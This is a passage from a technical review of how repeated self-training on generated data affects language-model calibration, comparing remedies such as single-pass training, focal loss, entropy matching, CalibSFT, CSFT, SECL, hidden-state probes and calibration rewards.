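The standard loop departs from the zero-update argument in two ways. First, the sampler truncates the distribution, so it always picks the most likely token when that token has a probability of at least 0.95. This happened at 73% of token positions at the start and at 90% after five rounds. Second, the model trains twice on a single sampled answer to each question.

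Sumit and colleagues removed these one at a time and then together. They also trained on a random half of the answers twice, which takes the same number of updates as training on all of them once. The table shows how much of the entropy in the model's generated answers remained after four rounds and how much calibration had drifted after five. The two rows with exact sampling come from single runs.

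| Training in each round | Sampling | Entropy left | Calibration drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| All answers, twice | top-p 0.95 | 40% | +0.049 |
| All answers, twice | exact | 54% | +0.026 |
| Half the answers, twice | top-p 0.95 | 60% | −0.003 |
| All answers, once | top-p 0.95 | 79% | −0.017 |
| All answers, once | exact | 101% | −0.073 |

Repetition caused most of the loss of entropy. Entropy fell by 40% when the model trained on half the answers twice, and by 21% when it trained on all of them once, with the same number of updates. With a single pass over exact samples, entropy stayed flat, at 0.292 nats in the first round and 0.296 four rounds later. Although it comes from one run, this result is good support for the zero-update argument.

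The drift column is harder to explain. Training twice on half the answers kept the model as well calibrated as training once on all of them, so the calibration benefit may have come simply from training less. The run with flat entropy finished 7.3 points underconfident, further from calibration than the standard loop. Sumit and colleagues reasonably call a single pass over untruncated samples the easiest protection against overconfidence, but this run suggests that making both changes could leave a model underconfident.

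Their explanation is that training on tokens the model already predicts confidently raises its confidence, while giving more weight to tokens it is unsure of lowers it. This fits all of their runs, but they proposed it after seeing the results and didn't test it separately. Part of the mismatch may also arise because the entropy and the drift were measured on different kinds of question.

### What the remedies changed

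Researchers have proposed many remedies for the damage from repeated self-training, usually judging them by accuracy or the quality of generated text. Sumit and colleagues tested how several of these remedies affect confidence.

Two of the remedies come from *ForTIFAI* (2025), which trained language models through six stages on generated text. *Truncated cross-entropy* excludes from the loss any token that the model already predicts with a probability above a threshold, here 0.9. *Focal loss* multiplies each token's loss by $(1-p)^\gamma$, where $p$ is the token's predicted probability. At $\gamma = 2$, a token with a probability of 0.9 gets a weight of 0.01, and one with a probability of 0.5 gets 0.25. In the Llama experiments, accuracy still declined over the stages, but more slowly than with ordinary cross-entropy.

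The researchers also tried an *entropy bonus*, which rewards the model during training for spreading out its probability. They tried training on two exact samples per question, and replacing half of the model's answers with the dataset's reference answers. The table gives averages over three runs. "Old temperature" is the temperature fitted to the original model, and "matched temperature" is a correction described below.

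| Change to the loop | AUROC | Drift | Accuracy of most confident fifth | ECE, old temperature | ECE, matched temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, before any round | 0.711 | 0 | 86.7% | 0.074 | – |
| None (standard loop) | 0.704 | +0.049 | 80.0% | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| Single pass | 0.727 | −0.017 | 84.4% | 0.091 | 0.080 |
| Truncated cross-entropy | 0.714 | −0.019 | 83.1% | 0.092 | 0.088 |
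| Entropy bonus | 0.715 | 0.000 | 83.1% | 0.080 | 0.083 |
| Focal loss | 0.742 | −0.132 | 90.8% | 0.147 | 0.094 |
| Two exact samples per question | 0.742 | −0.069 | 88.3% | 0.112 | 0.089 |
| Half reference answers | 0.720 | −0.190 | 88.1% | 0.192 | 0.074 |

Accuracy was between 56.3% and 56.9% in every case, so an accuracy score would not have separated any of these models.

A single pass, truncated cross-entropy and the entropy bonus all kept the model's overall confidence close to its accuracy, but none clearly improved AUROC. Focal loss and two samples per question improved AUROC but made the model underconfident. Focal loss left about 11 mistakes among the 120 most confident answers, compared with 24 in the standard loop and 16 before training. With four exact samples per question, the drift toward underconfidence reached −0.129 in a single run.

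The improvement in ranking may not have come from the focal loss itself. Focal loss gives confident tokens very little weight, so the model learns less from each answer. That could explain the improvement, because training on half the answers had already raised AUROC to 0.721. With three runs of each method, the researchers couldn't distinguish the two explanations.

Training on reference answers changed confidence the most. The entropy of the model's generated answers almost tripled over four rounds, presumably because the model was learning answers it would rarely have written itself. Replacing a quarter of the answers instead of half still produced a drift of −0.139 in one run.

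Filtering by confidence had the opposite effect. When the researchers trained only on the half of the answers in which the model was most confident, the drift was +0.046, compared with −0.003 for a random half and the same number of updates. This was one run with one selection rule, but you would expect the result because the model is trained to imitate its own most confident answers. Earlier work, as Sumit and colleagues point out, proved that a similar filter prevents model collapse in a simplified setting, so a remedy for collapse can make overconfidence worse.

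### Recalibrating by matching entropy

Temperature scaling normally needs questions with known answers, and a model that changes every round would need a new temperature each time. Sumit and colleagues tried to find each new temperature without labels. They calibrated the original model once with labels and recorded the average entropy of its predictions on the test questions. After each round, they chose the temperature that returned the new model's average entropy on those questions to the recorded value.

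In the ten-prompt example, choosing the temperature that restores the original model's entropy also recovers its distribution exactly. After $t$ rounds of keeping every correct sample, the model's distribution is the original raised to the power $t+1$ and renormalized. The entropy matches the original at a temperature of $t+1$, which is also the temperature that cancels the exponent.

For Qwen3-1.7B, the matched temperature gave an ECE within 0.010 of that from a temperature refitted on labels, for every version of the loop except one with label smoothing. The strongest evidence for matching comes from models that had drifted a long way. It reduced ECE from 0.147 to 0.094 after focal loss, and from 0.247 to 0.057 in an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained only on reference answers. Focal loss still ranked answers better than the standard loop after matching, with an AUROC of 0.750 against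 0.699, so combining the two kept the better ranking without the underconfidence.

The standard loop provides almost no evidence either way. Its ECE was 0.090 with the old temperature, 0.090 with the matched one and 0.089 with one refitted on labels. The researchers fitted on half of the questions and tested on the other half. Much of the measured error is probably noise, because with 300 questions in ten equal groups, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of roughly 0.06 or 0.07 by chance.

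Entropy matching also assumes that the model is about as accurate as it was at the start. That was true here because the loop did not use any information about which answers were right. If a correctness filter had raised accuracy from 50% to 80%, matching the old entropy would have pulled confidence back to around 50% and left the model about 30 points underconfident. Developers usually self-train a model to improve it, and in that case they still need some labelled questions.

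The comparison of remedies uses one small model and one test, with confidence read from option letters. Most AUROC differences are between 0.02 and 0.04, and the researchers didn't correct their significance tests for multiple comparisons. The repeated finding that confidence can move by 5 to 19 points while accuracy stays the same is fairly convincing, but the ranking of the remedies could easily change with another model or with written answers.

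The study's original question was whether calibration deteriorates before accuracy does. One of three runs supported this, the other two were inconclusive, and accuracy never clearly fell in any run. *Silent Collapse in Recursive Learning Systems* (2026) followed models until they visibly broke down, and found that predictive entropy fell well before the usual validation scores got worse. Calibration also collapsed in its experiments with repeated pseudo-labels. Falling entropy may therefore be a useful early warning, although it could also mean that the model is improving.

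### Calibrating before, during or after the rounds

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Huang and colleagues asked when a developer should calibrate a model that improves its answers over several rounds. Most of their rounds involve no training. The model answers a question, writes feedback on its answer, revises it and repeats the process. They tested an older Llama assistant and a reasoning model from DeepSeek on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects.

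Overconfidence generally grew over the rounds, and high-confidence answers were right less often in the fifth round than in the first. This resembles the change in the Qwen model's most confident answers, but the cause may be different. The older Llama became less accurate as it revised its answers, which raises ECE even if confidence stays the same. It also ran out of space in its 4,096-token context when its reasoning was long. These changes disappear when the conversation ends, while changes from fine-tuning stay in the weights. The paper's fine-tuning experiment doesn't fill this gap, because its training data came from another study.

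Huang and colleagues then compared calibrating once before the rounds, once after them, and in every round, using a small network that predicts a suitable temperature for each task. In the results section, calibrating once after the last round gave the lowest ECE, while calibrating in every round left it relatively high. For the older Llama, calibrating first or in every round gave a higher ECE than not calibrating at all. The abstract instead describes calibration in every round as the most effective way to reduce ECE. This is probably a mistake, since the paper's conclusion also favours calibrating afterwards.

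It makes sense that calibrating only at the start works badly, because the correction becomes outdated as the model's answers change. It is more surprising that calibrating in every round works badly, since that schedule also ends with a calibration. Huang and colleagues suggest that the revisions between calibrations dilute the correction. Another possibility is that the new temperature affects the answers the model goes on to revise, as well as its reported confidence. Sumit and colleagues avoided this by applying their corrected temperature only when evaluating the model, not when generating training data.

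### Model collapse and real data

Repeated rounds can also degrade the text a model produces. In *model collapse*, generative models trained on generated data first lose rare content and later produce output with little resemblance to the original data. Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model, on Wikipedia text and then repeatedly on text from the previous generation. Perplexity on real text worsened by 20 to 28 points, from a starting value of 34, and one ninth-generation sample was a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. They did not measure calibration, but their loop had stronger forms of both features that sharpened the Qwen model. It generated text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations, and trained on that text five times. Some of the damage may come from these choices rather than from recursion itself. In *Break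 Step*, Liu and Han (2026) found another such choice in their own experiments. Their sampling software gave every request in a batch the same random draws and repeated them each generation, so training kept reinforcing whichever phrases those draws happened to produce. In StableLM-2-1.6B, the share of four-word sequences that were unique fell from 98% to 15% in three generations, but stayed above 99% when each request had its own random seed. Shared seeds can't explain the result of Shumailov and colleagues, because beam search uses no random draws. Even with separate seeds, five of the eight models that Liu and Han tested drifted slowly and three became incoherent.

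The standard defence is to keep real data in the training set. Shumailov and colleagues found only minor degradation when they retained 10% of the original text. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues trained small language models from scratch on children's stories. Each round, they either replaced the old data with generated stories or added the generated stories to it. Log loss on real test stories rose when they replaced the data, and rose faster when they sampled at a temperature of 0.3 instead of 1. When they accumulated the data, log loss stayed level or fell. Earlier work had shown that in linear regression the error grows without limit if each round replaces the data, and Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove that it has a fixed upper limit if the data accumulate. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) cites a proof that training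 remains stable only if the share of real data is high enough, and *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that accumulating synthetic data can still produce a worse model than using real data alone. Real data also doesn't guarantee calibration, because it can keep a model's log loss from rising and still change its confidence a great deal, as the reference answers did when they left the Qwen model 19 points underconfident.

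## How can calibrated uncertainty be kept when training on self-generated data?

A single training pass, exact sampling, modified losses and entropy matching all limit how far confidence drifts, but they don't provide information about which of the model's answers are wrong. Developers have to supply that through the training data, a separate target for the confidence number, a better signal taken from inside the model, or a correction after training.

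### Keeping failed attempts for confidence only

The simplest change to the data is to limit how many solutions each easy problem contributes. In the ten-prompt example, keeping one correct solution per prompt from 16 tries prevented almost all of the overconfidence. But this requires extra sampling, and it still discards all the failed attempts.

CalibSFT, the method in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, adds wrong responses back into the training data. Each response contains reasoning, an answer and a confidence number. CalibSFT trains the model on all three parts of correct responses but only on the confidence number of wrong ones, so the model learns to assign low confidence to such attempts without learning to imitate them.

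The researchers sampled 50 responses from Qwen3-8B to each of about 37,000 mathematics questions. If $q$ is the share of the 50 that are right, and $z$ is 1 for a right response and 0 for a wrong one, the confidence target for that response is

$$c^* = \lambda q + (1-\lambda)z, \qquad \lambda = 0.5$$

Suppose the model solves a question in 30 of 50 attempts, and training assigns a confidence target of 80% to its correct responses and 30% to its incorrect ones. If the model can tell its correct responses from its incorrect ones, it would learn to state higher confidence in the correct ones. If it can't, it would learn to state 80% six times out of ten and 30% otherwise, which averages 60%, its true success rate.

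Most raw targets (61%) were exactly 0 or 1, so the researchers drew the same number of responses for each target value, 34,900 in all. The loss is

$$L = (1-\beta)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{right}}\!\left[-\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{t\in R}\ln p_t\right] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{all}}\!\left[-\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{t\in C}\ln p_t\right]$$

where $R$ is the set of reasoning and answer tokens in a response, $C$ is the set of confidence tokens, $p_t$ is the probability of token $t$, and $\beta$ is 0.5. Averaging within each part stops thousands of reasoning tokens from swamping a handful of confidence tokens. When the researchers trained on every part of every response, ECE was 27.7% without this averaging and 16.9% with it.

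| | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight mathematics tests, original model | 59.3% | 34.4% | 0.719 |
| Eight mathematics tests, CalibSFT | 58.5% | 14.2% | 0.799 |
| Eight other tests, original model | 45.4% | 46.9% | 0.657 |
| Eight other tests, CalibSFT | 46.4% | 25.5% | 0.612 |

Both calibration and ranking improved on mathematics. Ranking got worse on the other tests, so their lower ECE came mostly from lower confidence overall. If all the calibration error was overconfidence, mean confidence fell from about 92% to 72%.

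Drawing equal numbers of training responses for each target value makes half of them right and half wrong, whatever the model's real accuracy. This may explain why ECE rose slightly, from 13.3% to 14.1%, on MATH-500, where the model was right about 84% of the time. Without the balancing, ECE was a little worse on average, but AUROC and the Brier score were a little better. The balancing is mainly useful for later reinforcement learning, because it makes the model use many different confidence numbers.

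Sampling took about 147 GPU-hours and fine-tuning about 9. A smaller version with ten responses per question needed about 32 GPU-hours of sampling and reached nearly the same AUROC on mathematics (0.797). The method needs a way to check every answer, so it doesn't help with questions that have no known answer.

### Training only the confidence number

*Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) presents Confidence-Supervised Fine-Tuning (CSFT). The developer samples $K$ answers to a question, computes a confidence score from them, and fine-tunes the model to state that score after its answer. The loss covers only the confidence tokens.

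Suppose $K = 10$ and the correct answer to a question is 18. The model answers 24 seven times, 18 twice and 20 once. Two answers are right, so the label is 20%, and the loss is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to writing "20" as its confidence. All ten answers get the same label, including the two right ones, so the model can't learn from it which answers are wrong. CaOPD's target has the same limitation.

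This label measures correctness, because the formula Jang and colleagues use compares each sample with the known correct answer. They call it a "self-consistency" label, although that term usually refers to agreement among samples. A label based on agreement would be 70% here, and it would teach the model to state 70% confidence in the wrong answer, 24. If the most common answer had been right, both labels would have been 70%. They differ when the most common answer is wrong, which is also when a user most needs to see low confidence.

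On GSM8K, CSFT cut the ECE of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct from 0.207 to 0.057 and raised its AUROC from 0.506, near chance, to 0.813. On MATH-500, which was not in the training data, ECE fell from 0.473 to 0.178 and accuracy rose from 41.2% to 56.6%. If all the calibration error was overconfidence, mean confidence fell by about 14 points while accuracy rose by 15, so roughly half of the drop in ECE came from better answers.

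When they assigned the confidence labels at random in a control experiment, ECE on GSM8K was about 0.11, only 0.05 higher than with the correct labels and around half its value before training. About two thirds of the improvement therefore didn't require any information about the questions, so a lower ECE alone is weak evidence that the model learned something. The rise in AUROC is better evidence, since random labels give the model no way to rank its answers.

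The training also changed the reasoning, although the loss didn't cover it. The Llama model checked its own work in 20% of its responses, up from under 1.5%, mostly when its confidence was low. The opposite happened to models that learned from solutions written with the answer in view. The increase in self-checking could account for some of the gain in accuracy.

CSFT requires ten samples per training question and a small weight update. Like CalibSFT, it requires questions with known answers, and Jang and colleagues tested it only on two small models. When they placed the confidence prompt before the reasoning, accuracy fell below that of the original model.

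### Copying a better signal from the model

Some models judge a finished answer better than their stated confidence suggests. Hedna, Strich and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation*, use this difference to train stated confidence without known answers. Their method, SECL, runs while the model is in use:

1. The model answers a question and states its confidence.
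2. A frozen copy of the original model gives P(True) for that answer and for several alternatives.
3. SECL compares these probabilities to get a relative score. Without this step, a model that tends to accept any answer would give high scores to everything.
4. If the stated confidence and the score are more than one tenth-wide bin apart, a small weight update moves the stated confidence towards the score.

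SECL makes small updates. If the model states 90% confidence and the score is 30%, the target for that update is 82.5%. SECL also monitors the model's output entropy and starts updating only when the type of question seems to have changed, so it trained on 6% to 26% of the questions. The table shows results for a stream of 2,000 questions from four datasets.

| Model | ECE before | ECE after | ECE after, datasets reversed | AUROC before | AUROC after | AUROC of the "True" score |
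|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B | 0.170 | 0.050 | 0.068 | 0.510 | 0.587 | 0.694 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.225 | 0.083 | 0.189 | 0.684 | 0.643 | 0.718 |
| Gemma 2-2B | 0.256 | 0.056 | 0.149 | 0.558 | 0.548 | 0.650 |
| Phi-3.5-Mini | 0.251 | 0.110 | 0.173 | 0.600 | 0.521 | 0.675 |

ECE fell by 56% to 78% in the main experiment, but by only 16% to 60% when the datasets came in the opposite order. Ranking got worse in three of the four models, even though the "True" score ranked answers better than the stated confidence did in all four. The models therefore learned roughly how confident to be overall, but lost most of the score's information about individual answers.

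Part of the gain may come from the way SECL computes the score. With the formula and temperature that Hedna and colleagues give for the smaller Llama model, the score can't exceed 0.51 when there are four alternatives, however good the answer is. Training towards this score therefore tends to lower high confidence, which improves the ECE of almost any overconfident model.

Replacing SECL's "True" score with agreement among ten samples, while keeping the rest of the method the same, raised the smaller Llama's ECE to 0.432, from 0.170 before any training. This supports the earlier warning about agreement labels.

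SECL takes the equivalent of 1.8 to 4.6 forward passes per question, while computing the score every time takes six. It can't help a model whose self-check is worse than its stated confidence, such as Qwen 2.5-3B.

### Confidence from hidden states

A model's hidden states, the internal activations it computes as it processes and generates text, can hold better information about whether it is right. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* describes a way to teach a model to state this information. The researchers first trained a *probe* on 10,000 trivia questions with known answers. The probe is a logistic regression that uses the hidden state just before the answer to predict whether the answer will be right.

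They then sampled new responses and replaced every confidence number in them with the probe's estimate. In one response, Qwen3-14B wrongly named York as the first UK city to be a European City of Culture (it was Glasgow), with 85% confidence. The probe's estimate was 66%, so the training example kept the wrong answer but changed the confidence to 66%. Another language model removed responses whose wording no longer fitted the new number, and the researchers fine-tuned the base version of the model on the rest.

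| Source of stated confidence, Qwen3-14B | ECE, trivia test | ECE, three other factual tests | AUROC, three other factual tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.178 | 0.542 | 0.715 |
| Training on the share of correct samples | 0.093 | 0.227 | 0.747 |
| Training on the probe's estimates | 0.024 | 0.113 | 0.783 |
| Training on the probe's average for each question | 0.012 | 0.099 | 0.785 |

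The second row uses the same kind of label as CSFT. Those labels estimated the model's accuracy on each training question better than the probe did, but training on them produced a worse student. The researchers suggest that a student can learn the probe's ranking because it comes from information the model already has, but can only memorise the rest of the variation in the measured accuracies.

They tested this by separating the order of the labels from their values. Labels with the probe's order but the values of the measured accuracies lowered ECE on the other tests to 0.145, most of the way to 0.113. Labels with the order of the measured accuracies but the probe's values didn't lower it.

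During training only, the method needs known answers for the probe and access to the model's hidden states. The probe is much better at recognising questions the model doesn't know than at choosing between two answers to the same question, where its AUROC was only 0.65. It also doesn't detect confident misconceptions. On multiple-choice questions where the model picked the same wrong answer in every order of the options, the probe still gave an average score of 0.67.

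### Predicting how varied the answers would be

In *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty*, Phillips, Wu and colleagues (2026) left the language model unchanged and trained a small separate network to predict how the model's answers would vary. For each of 4,000 training questions, they sampled 32 answers and converted each into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The small network takes the model's hidden state at the end of the question as input and learns to predict the distribution of these embeddings. If the predicted distribution is wide, the model would probably give answers with many different meanings.

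Predicting the spread of a model's sampled answers requires no known answers for training, and the prediction can be used to flag likely errors before the model generates any text. On TriviaQA, the predicted spread had an average AUROC of 0.708 for detecting wrong answers, about the same as the spread of 32 actual samples (0.699). On MMLU, it did slightly worse than actual samples (0.623 against 0.647). A method that groups 32 samples by meaning reached 0.804 on TriviaQA, but it has to draw those samples for every new question.

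The small network outputs a measure of spread, so a developer still needs some known answers to convert it into a probability of being right. The quality of its predictions also varies between models, because the hidden state doesn't always contain enough information to predict the spread. Phillips and colleagues recommend testing the network on separate questions before relying on it, to check how well it reproduces the real spread.

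### Would the gains survive further self-training?

The papers on CSFT, SECL, the hidden-state method and Semantic Self-Distillation report no tests of what happens after another round of ordinary self-training. There are reasons to expect some of the gains to fade.

A stated confidence number is ordinary text, so the next round can train on it. If the developer keeps only correct responses, the filter will favour high numbers, as in the example of hesitant and assured solutions. The developer can avoid this by leaving the confidence tokens out of the loss or replacing the numbers before each round.

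The correct confidence values also change as the model's accuracy changes. In the CSFT example, the model was right twice in ten attempts. If further training raises this to six in ten and the model still states 20%, it is underconfident by 40 percentage points. CSFT therefore needs new samples after each round of training. A probe or a small network that reads hidden states may also need retraining, because the hidden states change with the weights.

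Majority-vote training would also cause a problem for Semantic Self-Distillation, because it removes the spread in sampled answers that the small network learns to predict. A developer who wants to use that spread has to collect the samples before majority-vote training.

The best evidence that calibration gains can last comes from CalibSFT. The researchers followed it with five reinforcement-learning methods that also reward calibrated confidence. In all five, starting from CalibSFT gave a lower final ECE than starting from the original model. With RLCR, for example, ECE fell from 14.5% to 8.6% on mathematics and from 31.2% to 18.2% on the other tests, and accuracy rose slightly.

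Their explanation is that reinforcement learning can only reward numbers the model actually states. If the model states confidence value $i$ with probability $\pi_i$, the gradient for that value's logit is

$$\pi_i\,(u_i - \bar u)$$

where $u_i$ is the expected reward for stating it and $\bar u$ is the average over all values. A value that the model states once in a thousand responses therefore gets almost no update, even if it would be the right one. In the three models the researchers examined, fewer than 5% of responses stated a confidence below 50%. CalibSFT makes low numbers common enough to learn from.

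These runs all included a reward for calibration, so they don't show that CalibSFT's effect on calibration would last through rounds that reward only correct answers or agreement. Fine-tuning for calibration can also come after reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on self-evaluations improved calibration in a Qwen model that had already been through reinforcement learning.

### Correcting confidence after training

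The simplest correction is to fit a new temperature after the last round, using questions with known answers. This takes very little computing, but the developer needs such questions for each kind of task, since the best temperature may differ between tasks.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, found a way to choose the temperature without known answers. They use the base model as a reference, because base models are often well calibrated when they answer directly. For a multiple-choice question, the base model gives a distribution $p$ over the options, and the later model gives logits $g$. The method chooses the temperature $\tau$ that minimises

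$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p\,\|\,\mathrm{softmax}(g/\tau)\bigr)$$

averaged over the questions on which the two models choose the same answer.

Questions on which the two models disagree would distort the fitted temperature. Suppose the base model gives A 70% and B, C and D 10% each, while the later model gives B 90%. No temperature can make the later model rank A first. Its closest match to the base model is 25% for every option, so this question always pushes the temperature up, even if B is right. More generally, the base model's confidence applies only to its own answer and doesn't measure how likely the later model's answer is to be right when the two differ.

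On MMLU, the method cut the ECE of Gemma-3-12B-Instruct from 23.7% to 8.6%. A temperature fitted with known answers gave 9.7%, though only a small set of those answers was available for each subject. The base model can come from a different developer. With the base version of Gemma-3-12B as the reference, the ECE of GPT-4o on medical questions fell from 21.2% to 7.0%. The only extra computation is running the base model on the calibration questions.

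For self-training, the restriction to agreed answers is also a weakness because it leaves out the questions on which training changed the model's answer. The method does not check whether those changes were improvements. If the model is right less often on these questions, a temperature chosen on the agreed ones could leave it overconfident on them. The method is also less suitable for long reasoning, where base models are often poorly calibrated.

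Neither way of choosing a temperature can generally repair a bad ranking. If a model gives a right answer 60% confidence and a wrong answer 80%, dividing the log-odds by 2 changes these to 55% and 67%. A higher temperature brings them closer together, but the wrong answer always has the higher confidence. The same is true of any correction that rescales confidence without changing the order, so AUROC stays the same.

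With three or more options, changing the temperature can occasionally reverse the order of two questions ranked by confidence, because the top probability also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other options. These reversals don't depend on which answer is right, so there is no reason to expect them to improve the ranking.

When the ranking is close to chance, such a correction can do no better than give every answer nearly the same confidence. When Hedna and colleagues fitted corrections using known answers, the smaller Llama model's confidences ended up between about 44% and 56%. Its ECE was low, but a user could learn very little from the numbers.

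A correction may also fail on questions unlike those it was fitted for. In the hidden-state study, a flexible, order-preserving correction cut Qwen3-14B's ECE to 0.013 on the trivia questions it was fitted for, but left it at 0.274 on the other three tests. Training on the probe's estimates gave an ECE of 0.113 on those three tests.

### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Reinforcement learning can also reward calibration directly. In RLCR, which Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, a response with stated confidence $c$ earns $z-(c-z)^2$, where $z$ is 1 if the response is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model that is right with probability $p$ earns the most on average by stating $c = p$. Its average reward is then $p^2$, so it also gains from being more accurate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that log loss would be riskier because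 it has no upper limit. With log loss, an attempt with a 20% chance of success would earn −0.30 on average, less than the 0 for a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2026), however, use a log score in *Rewarding Doubt*. Researchers disagree about whether RLCR reduces accuracy. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* reports that a method with separate rewards for reasoning and confidence beat RLCR's accuracy by 4.3% on Qwen3-8B, and gives a proof that the two goals conflict in overconfident models. But the proof treats accuracy as fixed in the calibration loss, so it ignores that more right answers also reduce overconfidence. With the same model but a different training setup, the CalibSFT researchers found no loss of accuracy. RLCR reached 65.3% on mathematics and 44.0% on other tests, against 64.2% and 43.9% with a reward for correctness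 alone.

### What to measure before and after each round

A developer needs a set of questions with known answers that never enters the training data, including some from subjects the training doesn't cover. The prompt and the way of reading confidence should stay the same throughout. Before the first round, the developer should calibrate the starting model and record its temperature. These measurements are then worth repeating after every round:

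| Measurement | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Accuracy, and mean confidence minus accuracy at the original temperature | whether the model has become overconfident or underconfident |
| ECE over only the groups where confidence exceeds accuracy | overconfidence that underconfidence elsewhere cancels in the average |
| Brier score or log loss | whether the probabilities have become better or worse overall |
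| AUROC, and accuracy among the most confident fifth of answers | damage to the ranking, which a new temperature generally can't repair |
| AUROC among answers to the same question | whether confidence identifies wrong answers or only hard questions |
| Number of different confidence values in regular use | confidence that has collapsed onto a few numbers |
| Agreement among samples, and pass@k | loss of variety, which can be an early warning |

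The second measure can reveal a problem that accuracy does not show. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* reports that during ordinary reinforcement learning on Qwen3-8B, this kind of calibration error rose from 0.312 to 0.362 on the 2024 AIME, while mean confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98.

It also helps to test how well confidence supports the decision it will be used for, such as whether to answer a question. The CalibSFT paper measured how many mathematics questions a model could answer while keeping its error rate below 10% and declining the rest. The model could answer 31.4% after RLCR alone and 62.6% when CalibSFT came before RLCR. Confidence scores that ranked every correct answer above every wrong one would have allowed 82.0%.

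Small changes in ECE may be noise, so the developer should first compare the models from before and after the latest round on the same questions, and repeat the training with more than one random seed. If confidence has drifted but still separates right answers from wrong ones as well as before, fitting a new temperature may be enough. If that separation has got worse, the developer should go back to the previous round's model and change the data or the confidence targets before continuing.
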